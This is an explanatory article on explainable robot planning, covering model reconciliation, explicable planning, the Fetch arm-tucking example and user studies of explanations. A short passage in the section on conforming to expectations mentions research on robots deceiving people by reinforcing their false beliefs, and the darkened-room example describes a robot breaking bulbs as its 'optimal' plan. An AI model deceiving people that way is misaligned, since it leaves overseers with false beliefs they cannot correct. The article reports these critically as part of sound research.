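# Explanation dialogue between robots and people: closing the gap between expected and actual behaviour

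## Why a robot's plan can surprise the person watching it

In an explanation dialogue, a robot and a person talk over several turns. The robot gives reasons for what it does, and the person can question those reasons, follow them up or object. Research on these dialogues draws on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to work out sequences of actions, and on the study of how people and robots work together. The dialogues are needed because a robot's plan can look wrong to the person watching even when it is the best one available, given everything in the robot's software. This happens when the person has a different idea of what the robot can do, what situation it is in or what its task is.

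### The Fetch robot

Fetch is a research robot with a mobile base, a torso that moves up and down, and an arm with a gripper. Before it drives anywhere, it has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso. Fetch Robotics' guide for new owners, *Getting Started*, warns that the robot may otherwise become unstable. The research model is no longer sold or supported as of 2024, according to Fetch Robotics' *Fetch & Freight Manual*, but researchers still use it as a worked example in the planning literature. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the example, with a photograph of what can happen when someone gets the rule wrong.

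The robot and a block are both at location 1, the gripper is empty, and the block should end up at location 2. The robot's plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put down the block. Each action has a cost of 1, so the plan has a cost of 4. Someone who doesn't know that the robot must tuck its arm before moving expects a three-step plan (pick up, move, put down) with a cost of 3, so the tuck seems unnecessary to them. If they are steering the robot, they may well skip the tuck, and the robot may topple.

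A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal. To find one, a planner (the program that searches for plans) works from a *model*, which consists of the starting situation, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and cost of each action. *Preconditions* are the facts that must hold before the robot can carry out the action. *Effects* are the facts that the action makes true or false. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book-length treatment of the subject, represent a situation as the set s of all facts that currently hold. An action is possible in s if s contains all its preconditions, and carrying it out produces a new situation:

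new s = (s without the facts the action makes false) together with the facts it makes true

The *cost* of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is *optimal* if no other plan reaches the goal at a lower cost. A sequence of actions that fails to reach the goal has infinite cost.

The definitions show why Fetch's plan has four steps. After the robot picks up the block, the state s contains neither "arm tucked" nor "torso lowered". Both are preconditions of the move action, so the robot cannot move yet. The tuck action has no preconditions and makes both facts true, because the torso lowers to let the arm rest on the base. The robot must pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down, so no plan can have fewer than four steps.

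### Two models of one robot

The person watching also works from a model of the robot, though they could rarely write it down. This *mental model*, M_H, is what the person takes the robot's model, M_R, to be. M_H is easy to confuse with the robot's model of the person, which the robot uses to predict where a colleague will walk or what help she will need. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguish the two in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* and point out that the planner never has M_H itself, only an approximation of it.

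The 2017 paper avoids this difficulty in the Fetch example by writing out both models in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The models have the same starting situation and goal but differ on two actions.

| Action | In M_R | In M_H |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Requires the robot to be at the departure point, with its arm tucked and its torso lowered | Requires only that the robot is at the departure point |
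| Tuck | Tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Tucks the arm |
| Crouch | Lowers the torso | Lowers the torso |

Now let π be the robot's plan, C(π, M) its cost in a model M, and C*(M) the cost of the best plan in that model. The surprising case is the one where

C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R), but C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H).

For Fetch, the left side is 4 = 4 and the right side is 4 > 3. The two models give the robot's plan the same cost and disagree only about what else the robot could have done. The inequality also covers the opposite kind of surprise, where the robot does something the person thought impossible, because such a plan fails in M_H and so has infinite cost there.

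Behaviour is *explicable* if it matches, or comes close to, what the person expects given M_H. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) brought the term into planning. In the yes-or-no sense set out in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), a behaviour is explicable if it is one of the plans the person would have expected. In the graded sense, a behaviour is more explicable the smaller its distance from the nearest expected plan. A designer can measure that distance by cost or by the actions the two plans share. Fetch's plan differs from the nearest expected plan by one unit of cost.

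Explicable behaviour can still be hard to predict. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, distinguish it from *predictable* behaviour, which lets the observer anticipate the remaining steps, and from *legible* behaviour, which helps the observer tell which of several goals the robot is pursuing. If two routes to a door are equally short, either one is explicable, but the observer cannot predict which the robot will take.

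### Where the difference comes from

With Fetch, the person is mistaken about the robot's actions. A person and a robot can just as easily hold different beliefs about the situation. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* takes its running example from urban search and rescue, where a robot is inside a damaged building and a commander outside directs it with a map made before the disaster. Rubble has closed some passages, and collapsed walls have opened others. The robot may leave most of these changes unreported because a commander who is running the whole operation has no attention to spare for each blocked door. The commander is then surprised when the robot takes a long detour around a corridor that the map shows as clear. People can also be wrong about the robot's goal. A robot whose task changed an hour ago will look aimless to a colleague who missed the change.

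When the two models differ, the surprised person is sometimes right and the robot wrong, although the notation treats M_R as the standard against which M_H is judged. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone asks a robot to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has difficulty moving around, which the person may not know, breaking the bulbs may be its optimal plan. Telling the person about the difficulty would explain the choice, but hardly anyone would then be content with it. "Optimal in M_R" means only that the plan is best according to the robot's model, and here that model gives too little weight to broken bulbs. The 2017 paper briefly allows for this, noting that a person who receives an explanation may accept it or may negotiate and get the robot's model changed instead.

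A person can also know all the facts and still not see that a plan is good. For example, someone who knows every distance on a delivery round with twenty stops cannot tell by looking whether the robot has chosen the shortest order. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) therefore treat weaker reasoning and a differing mental model as separate reasons for explaining a plan. They call the remedies "inference reconciliation" and "model reconciliation" respectively, and hold that there is nothing to explain when the person's reasoning ability and model both match the robot's.

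The inequality above covers only surprise caused by a difference between the robot's model and the person's. C*(M_H) is the cost of the best plan in the mental model, even if no person could find that plan, so the formula gives no gap for the delivery round although the person is puzzled. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that almost all the work they surveyed assumed perfectly rational observers, or "(super-)humans", and Sreedharan and colleagues still list better models of limited reasoning as future work. Diagnosing the cause of the surprise correctly matters because repeating facts a person already knows doesn't help if they couldn't work out the plan from those facts.

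### Changing the behaviour or changing the expectation

One response, called explicable planning, is for the robot to look for a plan that it can execute and that is as close as possible to the one the person expects. In the damaged building, the robot might clear some rubble and take the corridor on the commander's map. This is less efficient, but the commander will understand the movement without needing to attend to an explanation. The approach works only if a suitable plan exists. For Fetch, none does, because the three-step plan is impossible in M_R and every plan that works includes a tuck that looks unnecessary in M_H.

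The other response is for the robot to keep its optimal plan and correct the person's mental model, for example by explaining that "moving requires a tucked arm". Once M_H contains that precondition, the three-step plan fails there too and the four-step plan becomes the best available, so it is no longer surprising. (The person still doesn't know that the torso must come down, but that makes no difference for this plan.) Researchers call this model reconciliation. It takes the person time and attention, and it works only if they believe and understand the correction, but the correction lasts. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that the need for explanation falls as mental models come into line with the real one, and they use this to explain why people who have worked together for years can do so almost without speaking.

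### From soliloquy to conversation

Programs explained plans long before 2017, and the earlier work that Chakraborti and colleagues cited that year includes a 1990 paper by Kambhampati, one of the colleagues. A well-known method explains why an action is in a plan by tracing a chain of causes from the action to the goal. For Fetch, the chain would be that tucking the arm makes moving possible, moving brings the robot to location 2, and being there makes it possible to put the block down where it belongs. Every link comes from M_R. Chakraborti and colleagues called this kind of explanation a "soliloquy" because the planner justifies its decision in terms of its own model, and the method assumes that the justification will also help the listener. They granted that it could help an expert who is debugging the planner and knows its model well.

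In the Fetch case, the soliloquy would have worked, but only because the causal chain happens to contain the one fact the person lacks. In a plan of fifty steps, that fact would sit unmarked among dozens that the listener already knew. The rescue robot presents a worse problem. The commander wants to know why the robot did not use the corridor, which is blocked by rubble. No causal chain through the robot's actual route will include the rubble, because the corridor is not on that route. An explanation drawn only from the steps of the plan can therefore be entirely true and still omit the fact the commander needs. To find that fact, a planner has to compare M_R with M_H.

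Most of this framework comes from one group, Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, and its assumptions recur from paper to paper. For support from outside planning, the group cites research on how people explain things to each other, usually Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). This survey of philosophy and psychology for computer scientists describes human explanation as contrastive, selective and social.

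Explanation is contrastive because people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened rather than something else. Philosophers call what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would account for that just as well. The foil often goes unspoken, but people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected, and then the foil is what they had expected. For a surprised observer of Fetch, the foil is the three-step plan. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) similarly argues that the foil should represent the decision-maker's own reasoning, so that the explanation can address the gap in that reasoning.

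The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all explanation is contrastive and, according to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), thinks traditional theories could deal with contrast anyway. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some why-questions have no foil. People ask these questions because they are curious about how a fact fits into the world, and a proper answer lays out an unbroken chain of causes. But Van Bouwel and Weber also say that people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens, so their objection doesn't change Miller's account of the surprised observer. It does suggest that a causal chain might be a better answer for a visitor who simply wonders how Fetch gets about.

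Explanations are selective because events have so many causes. A complete account of why Fetch tucks its arm would include the weight of the arm, the shape of the base and the decisions of the engineers, and nobody wants all of that. People pick one or two causes from a practically endless number. The foil, which is the event they expected instead, guides their choice because they can leave out any cause that would have produced it equally well. Contrastive questions are therefore easier to answer than they look, since the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases.

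Explanation is social in that it passes knowledge from one party to another, so the explainer has to start from some belief about what the explainee believes. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a colleague. In planning, M_H represents this belief. The explainee can also respond with questions and objections. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of small creatures and has labelled one a spider. A person asks why it isn't a beetle, and the program replies that the creature has eight legs and beetles have six. When the person asks how it counted eight, the program highlights the legs. The person then objects that an octopus has eight legs too, and the program answers that it only classifies arthropods. To take part in such an exchange, a program has to keep track of what it has already told the person and what the person has probably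 inferred from it.

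## Planning to behave as the person expects

A robot that does what the person expects needs no explanation dialogue. Explicable planning aims for this, and in some settings it is a better choice than explaining. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) mentions two such settings, one where the person is busy with critical work and an explanation would add to their burden, and another where limits on communication rule out explanations.

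### Measuring the distance

The planner needs a number for how far a plan lies from the person's expectation. Let E be the set of plans the person expects, which researchers usually take to be the plans with the lowest cost in M_H, and let D measure the distance between two plans. The *inexplicability score* of the robot's plan π is its distance from the nearest expected plan:

IE(π) = the smallest D(π, π′) over all plans π′ in E.

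Among the plans that work in M_R, the planner then looks for the one that minimises

C(π, M_R) + α · IE(π),

where the weight α sets how much extra cost the robot should accept to come one unit closer to the expectation. The robot cannot simply plan with M_H, because the plans it finds there may be impossible or ruinously expensive in M_R.

The simplest choice for D is the difference between the two plans' costs in M_H. Kulkarni and colleagues use three other distances, each running from 0 to 1. *Action distance* is 1 minus the share of actions that the plans have in common. Fetch's plan and the expected plan share three actions out of four, so their action distance is 0.25. *Causal-link distance* applies the same calculation to causal links. A causal link consists of an action, a fact it makes true and the next action, which needs that fact. *State-sequence distance* compares the situations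 in the two plans after each step, and counts the maximum difference for any step without a counterpart.

A single distance measure can miss differences that bother people. Suppose a self-driving car signals left and then edges into the left lane in three small moves. If it moves first and signals afterwards, the action distance is zero because the actions are the same, but only signalling first looks sensible. State-sequence distance captures this difference, but an extra step early in a plan puts every later situation out of line with its counterpart, while the same step at the end counts only once.

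### Searching with a known mental model

In some settings a designer can write M_H down. Households and factories, for example, often have clear norms for how a task should be done. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that in search and rescue, the person and the robot may start with the same model, and their models may differ only as the robot's sensors gather new information. The robot can then keep the original model as its estimate of M_H.

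Even with M_H, the search is harder than ordinary planning. A planner builds plans step by step and keeps a set of unfinished ones. If it minimises cost alone, it can discard an unfinished plan once it costs more than a finished one, because adding steps never lowers its cost. Explicability, however, can fall or rise as steps are added. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. The first two actions make sense to other drivers and the third does not, so the share of sensible actions falls from 2/2 to 2/3. In contrast, a plan that starts with one odd action and continues with three sensible ones rises from 0 to 3/4. The first finished plan may therefore not be the most explicable one, and an unfinished plan with a low share may lead to a better one.

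Their remedy is *reconciliation search*, which is unrelated to model reconciliation. The designer sets a maximum plan cost. The planner repeatedly extends whichever unfinished plan currently looks most explicable. It stores each finished plan and keeps searching until it has covered the plans within the limit. If stopped early, it returns the best plan found so far. The drawback is the amount of searching, since a high limit admits a great many plans.

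This difficulty disappears in the special case where D is based on the cost difference and every action costs 1. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, show that an ordinary planner can then find the most explicable plan. The planner keeps two copies of every fact, one for M_R and one for M_H, and allows an action only if its preconditions hold in both. A plan that works in M_H cannot cost less than the best plan there, so the shortest plan that works in both models is the closest to what the person expects.

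### Learning what people find odd

A distance formula is a guess about what will bother an observer. Kulkarni and colleagues (2016) kept M_H as a written model but used people's ratings to learn how to combine the three distances. They tested this on a simulated self-driving car and on a real Fetch robot making deliveries in an office.

For the car, 20 people with driving licences watched simulations of 40 plans and marked each action as explicable or not. A plan's rating was the share of its actions that a person marked as explicable, and the study collected 159 such ratings. The participants also answered eight questions about how a self-driving car should behave. All 20 said that it should signal before changing lanes. The researchers built M_H from the majority answers and left out two questions on which opinion was divided. (For a question about four-way stops, the tally in the paper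 points to one answer and the text to the other.)

They then fitted several statistical models to predict a plan's rating from its three distances. The best was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It accounted for 90% of the variation in the ratings, while ridge regression, a linear method, accounted for 54%. This suggests that people do not judge a plan by a weighted sum of the distances, although a flexible method can fit a small set of ratings too closely.

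The more informative test used 13 new driving problems and 10 raters. The plans from reconciliation search got higher ratings than the lowest-cost plans on all 13. On six problems, the more explicable plan also had the lowest cost, so the planner only had to choose the right plan among those of equal cost. On the other seven, the more explicable plan had a higher cost.

In the office, Fetch carried drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. The lowest-cost plan put a drink and a device on the tray together, at the risk of a spill over the electronics. A domain expert wrote M_H to give this combination a higher cost. With only 40 training ratings, the random forest accounted for 75% of the variation. Nine people then rated plans for eight new problems and preferred the explicable ones, all of which had higher costs because the robot made separate trips. The robot may not have lost anything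 by this, since its own cost figures underrated a risk that the person's expectation included, much as with the broken light bulbs.

Zhang and colleagues had addressed the harder case, in which nobody can write M_H down. They assumed that people make sense of a plan by assigning each action to a task. For a rover that gathers resources on a grid, the tasks might be "collect", "store" and "observe". If the rover heads for an observation point and turns back before reaching it, an observer can't assign the step back to any task, so it counts as inexplicable. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that people can assign to a task. A conditional random field (a statistical model for labelling sequences) learns from labelled plans to predict how people would label a new one. The planner can use these predictions to choose among finished plans or to guide its search.

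The rover trials were simulations in which a rule assigned the labels. To make the rover behave oddly, Zhang and colleagues gave it extra places to visit that the imaginary observer didn't know about. The predicted explicability mostly fell between 50% and 150% of the true value, which was accurate enough to pick better plans than random choice when the rover had more hidden places to visit. In the trials for which they report plan length, the planner chose plans for their predictability, which also raised explicability. Zhang and colleagues put the added length at about 10%, but their averages for the six trials show increases from almost nothing to 12%, on plans of 22 to 24 steps.

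The same study also used a physical robot, which built towers from light and heavy blocks. The blocks looked alike to people, but the robot could tell them apart by markers. Lifting a heavy block took more effort, so the robot sometimes moved several light blocks to avoid moving one heavy one. The planner was trained on 23 problems and tested on eight new ones, and 13 people recruited on campus labelled videos of the results.

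| Average over the eight problems | Cheapest plans | Explicable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that people could assign to the task | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Overall comprehensibility, from 1 to 10 | 6.92 | 9.65 |

The differences are large and statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the researchers picked test problems on which odd-looking plans were likely. In 19 of the 23 training problems the optimal plan was already the most explicable one, so the average gain over all towers would be much smaller. Zhang and colleagues also hoped that explicable robots would let people concentrate on their own work, but the study did not test this because participants watched videos and had no other work to do.

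Learning labels spares the designer from writing M_H, but the labels show only which actions puzzle people. The planner cannot correct the false belief that makes an action puzzling, because the labels do not identify it.

### Changing the workspace

Sometimes it is easier to change the room than the plan. In the 2020 paper by Kulkarni and colleagues, a robot waiter carries food from a kitchen to two booths. It cannot pass between two of the tables and has to go round them, but the customers don't know this and expect it to take the direct route. If the restaurant put up two barriers, the customers would expect the detour too. The barriers change M_H without the robot having to explain anything or alter its route. The researchers call this *environment design*. It also covers changes to the robot itself, which might make the expected route possible or easier.

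A barrier costs money once, while an odd or roundabout plan has a cost every time the robot carries it out. For a task repeated T times, the method looks for the set of alterations that minimises

α · IE · (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) + β · (cost of the alterations) + κ · T · (cost of the robot's plan),

where IE is the lowest score the robot can achieve in the altered room, and α, β and κ are weights. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later surprises count for less, on the assumption that people get used to a robot's habits. With γ at 0.9, ten runs of the task add up to about 6.5 times the surprise of one run. In a simulation of the restaurant with six possible barriers, the method put up none for a single visit and chose the two barriers when it planned for ten.

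The last term is needed because a robot locked in a cage is perfectly explicable but never serves anyone. It also means that more repetition does not always favour an alteration. In a benchmark problem about delivery trucks, the available alterations forced the driver to get out before anyone loaded or unloaded. With γ at 0.9, the total surprise can never exceed ten times that of a single run, but the extra step adds to the last term on every run. For 50 repetitions, the best design was to change nothing. Barriers in a restaurant avoid this problem because they don't lengthen the robot's route.

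For single-run planning in three benchmark domains, the alterations cut the average inexplicability score by 85%, 59% and 29%. The cost of the robot's plans rose by 8 to 10% in two of the domains and did not change in the third. The score grows exponentially with the cost difference, so removing two unexpected steps is enough to cut it by 85%. No people took part, and the researchers invented the false beliefs, such as that a robot could move diagonally across a grid. They also acknowledge that in practice some "alterations" might consist of telling the person about a rule, which is very close to explanation.

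### What conforming costs, and when it fails

A robot that conforms to a person's false belief leaves that belief in place. With the towers, the explicable plan moved the heavy block as if it weighed no more than the others. Someone watching would still think all the blocks were light, and would have slightly more reason to. In 2016 Kulkarni and colleagues listed deceiving people, by conforming to their wrong expectations or reinforcing them, as an extreme direction for later research. The methods above also treat M_H as fixed while the robot acts. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) instead models a person who revises M_H while watching the robot, by roughly rational inference from its actions.

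Conforming to the person's expectations can also be dangerous. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) describes a robot arm that hands a box to a person, who expects it at the nearer of two spots, beside a cup. If the cup is empty, the robot may as well put the box there. If the cup has water in it, knocking it over could cause an electric shock, and the person may not notice the water. A planner that minimises a weighted sum might choose the nearer spot in both cases, because nothing in the sum limits how much the robot may sacrifice to be explicable. Reconciliation search does have a maximum cost, but Kulkarni and colleagues set it high for the car to avoid missing the most explicable plans.

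Hanni and colleagues replace the sum with a constraint. They work with *policies*, rules that give an action for every situation, because the outcomes of actions are uncertain. Let V(π, M) be the total reward that policy π can expect in model M, with later rewards counting for less, and V*(M_R) the highest total possible in the robot's model. The robot should then

maximise V(π, M_H), subject to V(π, M_R) ≥ δ · V*(M_R) in every situation.

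The designer picks δ between 0 and 1. If rewards are positive, a δ of 0.9 lets the robot give up at most a tenth of the reward it could achieve. The constraint rules out the nearer spot when the cup is full, because that choice scores too low in M_R, but allows it when the cup is empty. The exact algorithm starts from the best policy in M_R, makes it worse one action at a time, and stops pursuing a sequence of changes as soon as it breaks the limit.

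This bound is on average reward, so it protects people only as far as danger lowers that average. Hanni and colleagues state this assumption. A policy that risks a rare but terrible accident could still satisfy the bound if the designer sets the penalty for the accident too low or chooses a lax δ.

Robots that learn their behaviour can do harm while they are still learning. In *Explicable Policy Search*, Gong and Zhang extended explicable planning to learning, but without a safety bound. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) aim to keep the risk low both during and after learning.

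Changing α or δ does not help if the robot, like Fetch, has no explicable plan to choose. Fetch's lowest possible score is one unit of cost, which it gets with the same four-step plan that surprised the person. An explicable planner would return that plan as the best available, and the person would be as puzzled as before.

A worse case arises in the damaged building if the only way to a trapped person is through a collapsed wall that the commander's map shows as intact. Every plan that succeeds in M_R then fails in M_H. The cost-based distance in the 2020 paper gives all of these plans an infinite score, so it cannot rank them. The robot could still explain itself, and *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) combines explanations with explicable plans.

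## Computing what the robot should say

A robot that corrects someone's mental model has to choose which corrections to give. In the damaged building, it may have found dozens of changes missing from the commander's map, and most of them have nothing to do with its route. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues turned this choice into a search problem that a computer can solve.

### Searching through models

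A *model reconciliation problem* consists of M_R, M_H and a plan π that is optimal in M_R. Its solution is a set E of model updates. Write M_H + E for the mental model after the person has taken in the updates. E explains the plan if

C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E),

because someone who plans with the corrected model can then find nothing cheaper than π. The 2017 definition also accepted updates that only narrow the gap between the two costs. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, require the gap to close.

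To find E, the program writes each model as a list of elementary statements, such as "at the start, the gripper is empty", "moving requires a tucked arm" or "tucking costs 1". An update to the person's model, M_H, either adds a statement found only in the robot's model, M_R, or deletes one found only in M_H. Each update therefore brings M_H one step closer to M_R and is true as far as the robot knows.

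The search starts from M_H with no updates. At each step, the program uses a planner to find the cost of the best plan in the current model. If this equals the cost of π, the search stops and returns the updates made to that model. If not, the program creates a new model for each update it could still make and adds these models to a queue. It always continues with the model with the fewest updates, so it tries all single updates before any pair, and all pairs before any set of three. The first explanation it finds is therefore as short as possible.

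With n differences between the models, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of updates, and checking each one means solving a planning problem. The program reduces this work by first trying updates to actions that appear in π or in the plan that currently beats it. An update to any other action cannot change which of the two plans is cheaper.

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that when a person believes a plan is impossible, the robot must do more than show that it is possible. Suppose the robot reaches a trapped person through a collapsed wall that the commander's map shows as intact. Once the commander hears about the wall, they can see that the route is possible. But if the map also shows a shorter corridor that is in fact blocked, the commander will ask why the robot didn't take it. The search for an explanation therefore continues until the explanation covers the corridor too.

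### Requirements that pull against each other

Chakraborti and colleagues set four requirements for an explanation. It is *complete* if the equation above holds. It is *concise* if it contains few updates, on the assumption that a longer explanation is harder to take in. It is *monotonic* if it stays complete whatever else the person later learns about M_R. Formally, the equation must hold for E and for every larger set of true updates that contains E. It is *computable* if the robot can work it out with little computation.

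The simplest explanation to compute is a *model patch*, which gives the person every difference between the two models. It is complete and monotonic because it leaves nothing to learn, but it can be very long. A *plan patch* gives only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan. It has the same flaw as the soliloquy, because it would leave out the blocked corridor, which is not on the robot's route.

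The search described above produces a *minimally complete explanation*, the smallest set of updates after which the plan is optimal in the mental model. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest set that is both complete and monotonic. An approximate version of the minimally complete explanation replaces the check for optimality with quicker tests. The plan must work in the changed model, either its cost must have fallen there or the plan the person expected must have failed, and each of its actions must contribute to a later step or the goal.

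| Explanation | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model patch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimally complete | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the problem |
| Minimally monotonic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the problem |
| Approximate minimally complete | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Chakraborti and colleagues gave these ratings, and they rated the plan patch generously. In their own tests, it contained four to ten of the ten differences in two domains and all five in a third.

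### The Fetch explanation, case by case

Fetch's model differs from the person's in three statements, so there are eight possible sets of updates, few enough to check by hand. Fetch's plan throughout is to pick up, tuck, move and put down. The crouch action lowers only the torso.

| What the robot tells the person | Best plan in the corrected M_H | Cost of that plan | Cost of the robot's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
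| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | 3 | 4 |
| Moving needs a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 |
| Moving needs a lowered torso | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | 4 | Infinite |
| Tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, move, put down | 3 | 4 |
| Moving needs a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | 5 | Infinite |
| Moving needs a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 |
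| Moving needs a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | 4 | 4 |
| All three | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 |

The search starts in the first row and then tries the three single updates. "Moving needs a tucked arm" is enough on its own, so it is the minimally complete explanation. The other two updates fail. If the person hears only that moving needs a lowered torso, they will think the robot's plan is impossible, because in their model tucking doesn't affect the torso. If they hear only that tucking lowers the torso, they still see no reason to tuck.

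Suppose the robot has told the person about the arm, and they later read in the manual that the torso has to be down as well. This puts them in the fifth row. Everything they have learned is true, but the robot's plan looks wrong again. As far as they know, the robot should tuck its arm and then crouch, and it never crouches. The minimally complete explanation is therefore not monotonic.

To find a monotonic explanation, the program searches in the other direction. It starts from M_R, where the person would know everything, and looks for the largest set of statements that the robot can hold back. The plan must stay optimal whether the robot holds back the whole set or any part of it. Fetch cannot hold back the fact that tucking lowers its torso, since that leads to the fifth row. It can hold back either of the requirements for moving, but not both, because the person would then expect the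 three-step plan again. So the smallest monotonic explanation has two updates, one fewer than the full difference. The plan patch has all three because the plan includes both moving and tucking.

There are two minimally monotonic explanations, and the definition doesn't favour either. Chakraborti and colleagues present the one that mentions the lowered torso and the effect of tucking. Someone who hears it would think it equally good to crouch and drive off with the arm stretched out. If that person is steering, the robot may topple, as it did at the start of the example. The other explanation, which mentions the tucked arm and the effect of tucking, doesn't have this problem. Optimality allows ties, so an explanation can show that the robot's plan is as good as any other without showing that the others are safe.

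Sreedharan and colleagues mention an earlier study by their group in which people interpreted theoretically equivalent explanations differently and seemed to prefer those about the effects of actions. A designer can build in such preferences by penalizing some updates more than others, without changing how the search works.

### How long the search takes

Chakraborti and colleagues measured the search on three standard planning domains, with four problems in each. They created the mental models by deleting preconditions and effects at random.

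| Domain | Differences | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 10 | 2–3 updates, found in 12–127 seconds | 3–5 updates, found in 305–1,101 seconds |
| Rover (planetary exploration) | 10 | 1–2 updates, found in 13–105 seconds | 1–2 updates, found in 2,018–3,801 seconds |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 5 | 4–5 updates, found in 71–100 seconds | 4–5 updates, found in 9–14 seconds |

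In the first two domains, both kinds of explanation are much shorter than the full list of differences. In Logistics, nearly every difference mattered to the plan, so the explanations could leave out little. The monotonic search was very quick there because the program established this at once and stopped.

Search time grows steeply with the number of differences. For one Blocksworld problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Trying the relevant updates first cut the times in Blocksworld by about 30% to 65% but barely changed them in the other two domains. The approximate version usually gave explanations of the same size. On two Logistics problems, it returned three updates where a complete explanation needs five, so a person who planned carefully with those three could still find a better plan than the robot's.

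A robot in a conversation can't spend two hours on an answer. These times are from 2017, and a faster planner would reduce them, but each additional difference still doubles the number of possible explanations.

### How people explain, and what they make of explanations

Chakraborti and colleagues reported two studies at HRI 2019, a conference on human-robot interaction. Both were set in a simulated damaged building, and people gave the explanations in one and received them in the other.

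The explainers played the robot inside the building. One side of the page showed them the true map, with rubble in some passages and a route drawn on it, and the other showed a teammate's out-of-date map. They had to mark changes on the teammate's map until the teammate would see that the route was possible and the best available. The researchers recruited 27 people through a department mailing list, dropped five who had misunderstood the instructions, and had each of the others explain 12 routes. Ten of these people were told to use as little information as they could, and the other twelve had no further restrictions.

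The group without restrictions mostly gave the complete list of differences, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The other group mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Few people in either group gave plan patches. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the first group had little reason to be brief because the lists were short and there was no time limit. Even so, the result fits poorly with Miller's account of explanation as selective, since people here were selective mainly when asked to be.

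The study cannot show whether people would point out model differences unprompted when explaining a plan, because the researchers showed everyone how to annotate a map and then asked for annotations, which they acknowledge was priming. The extra comments that many participants wrote without being asked are more informative. Some of these compared the cost of the route with that of particular alternatives. In the questionnaire, most of the unrestricted group agreed that map updates were necessary to explain their plans, but they were less sure that updates were sufficient. In their summary of results, the researchers nevertheless report that participants largely agreed on both.

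In the second study, 27 people played the commander outside the building. For each of the same 12 maps, the robot proposed a route, and the player judged whether it was the best one or only a workable one. A player who was unsure could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or skip the problem. Players gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for an explanation. The researchers also told players they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, although the game had none. When the robot's route was the best one on its own map, the explanation was randomly chosen from a model patch, a minimally complete explanation and a version of the plan patch. On six of the maps, some players instead got an explicable route or a compromise between the explicable route and the robot's best one.

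Chakraborti and colleagues report that players who asked for an explanation "overwhelmingly" judged the route correctly with all three types. They present the rates as a chart and report no significance test. After a model patch or a minimally complete explanation, the correct answer was that the route was the best one. On some maps the plan patch showed only that the route was workable, and there the researchers counted "workable" as correct even though the route was in fact the best. (The paper gives the number of these maps as four in one place and five in another.) The study therefore measured whether people drew the conclusion that their explanation supported, which on those maps could mean underrating the robot's route.

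The analysis also left out everyone who had not asked for an explanation. The theory predicts that players will want an explanation when the robot's route is worse than the best route on their own map, but they didn't ask for one in about 40% of these cases. When the route was the best one on their map, and so needed no explanation, they asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues gave more detail in a 2018 preprint, where this last figure is based on 40 cases. (The preprint's case counts add up to 447, although 27 people judging 12 maps each make only 324.) The preprint also shows that players fell into two clusters, one much more likely to ask than the other.

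Most players found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the game. No group played without explanations, so the players' trust could equally have grown because the robot never proposed an impossible route.

### Where the assumptions give way

The basic method assumes the robot knows M_H. This was almost true in the studies, because the researchers had given the players their maps. Outside the laboratory the robot has only an estimate of M_H, and if the estimate is wrong, even a short, true explanation can fail. Suppose the person already knows that Fetch has to lower its torso, but the robot's estimate doesn't include this. When the robot explains that moving needs a tucked arm, the person is left in the situation shown in the fifth row of the table, where the plan looks impossible.

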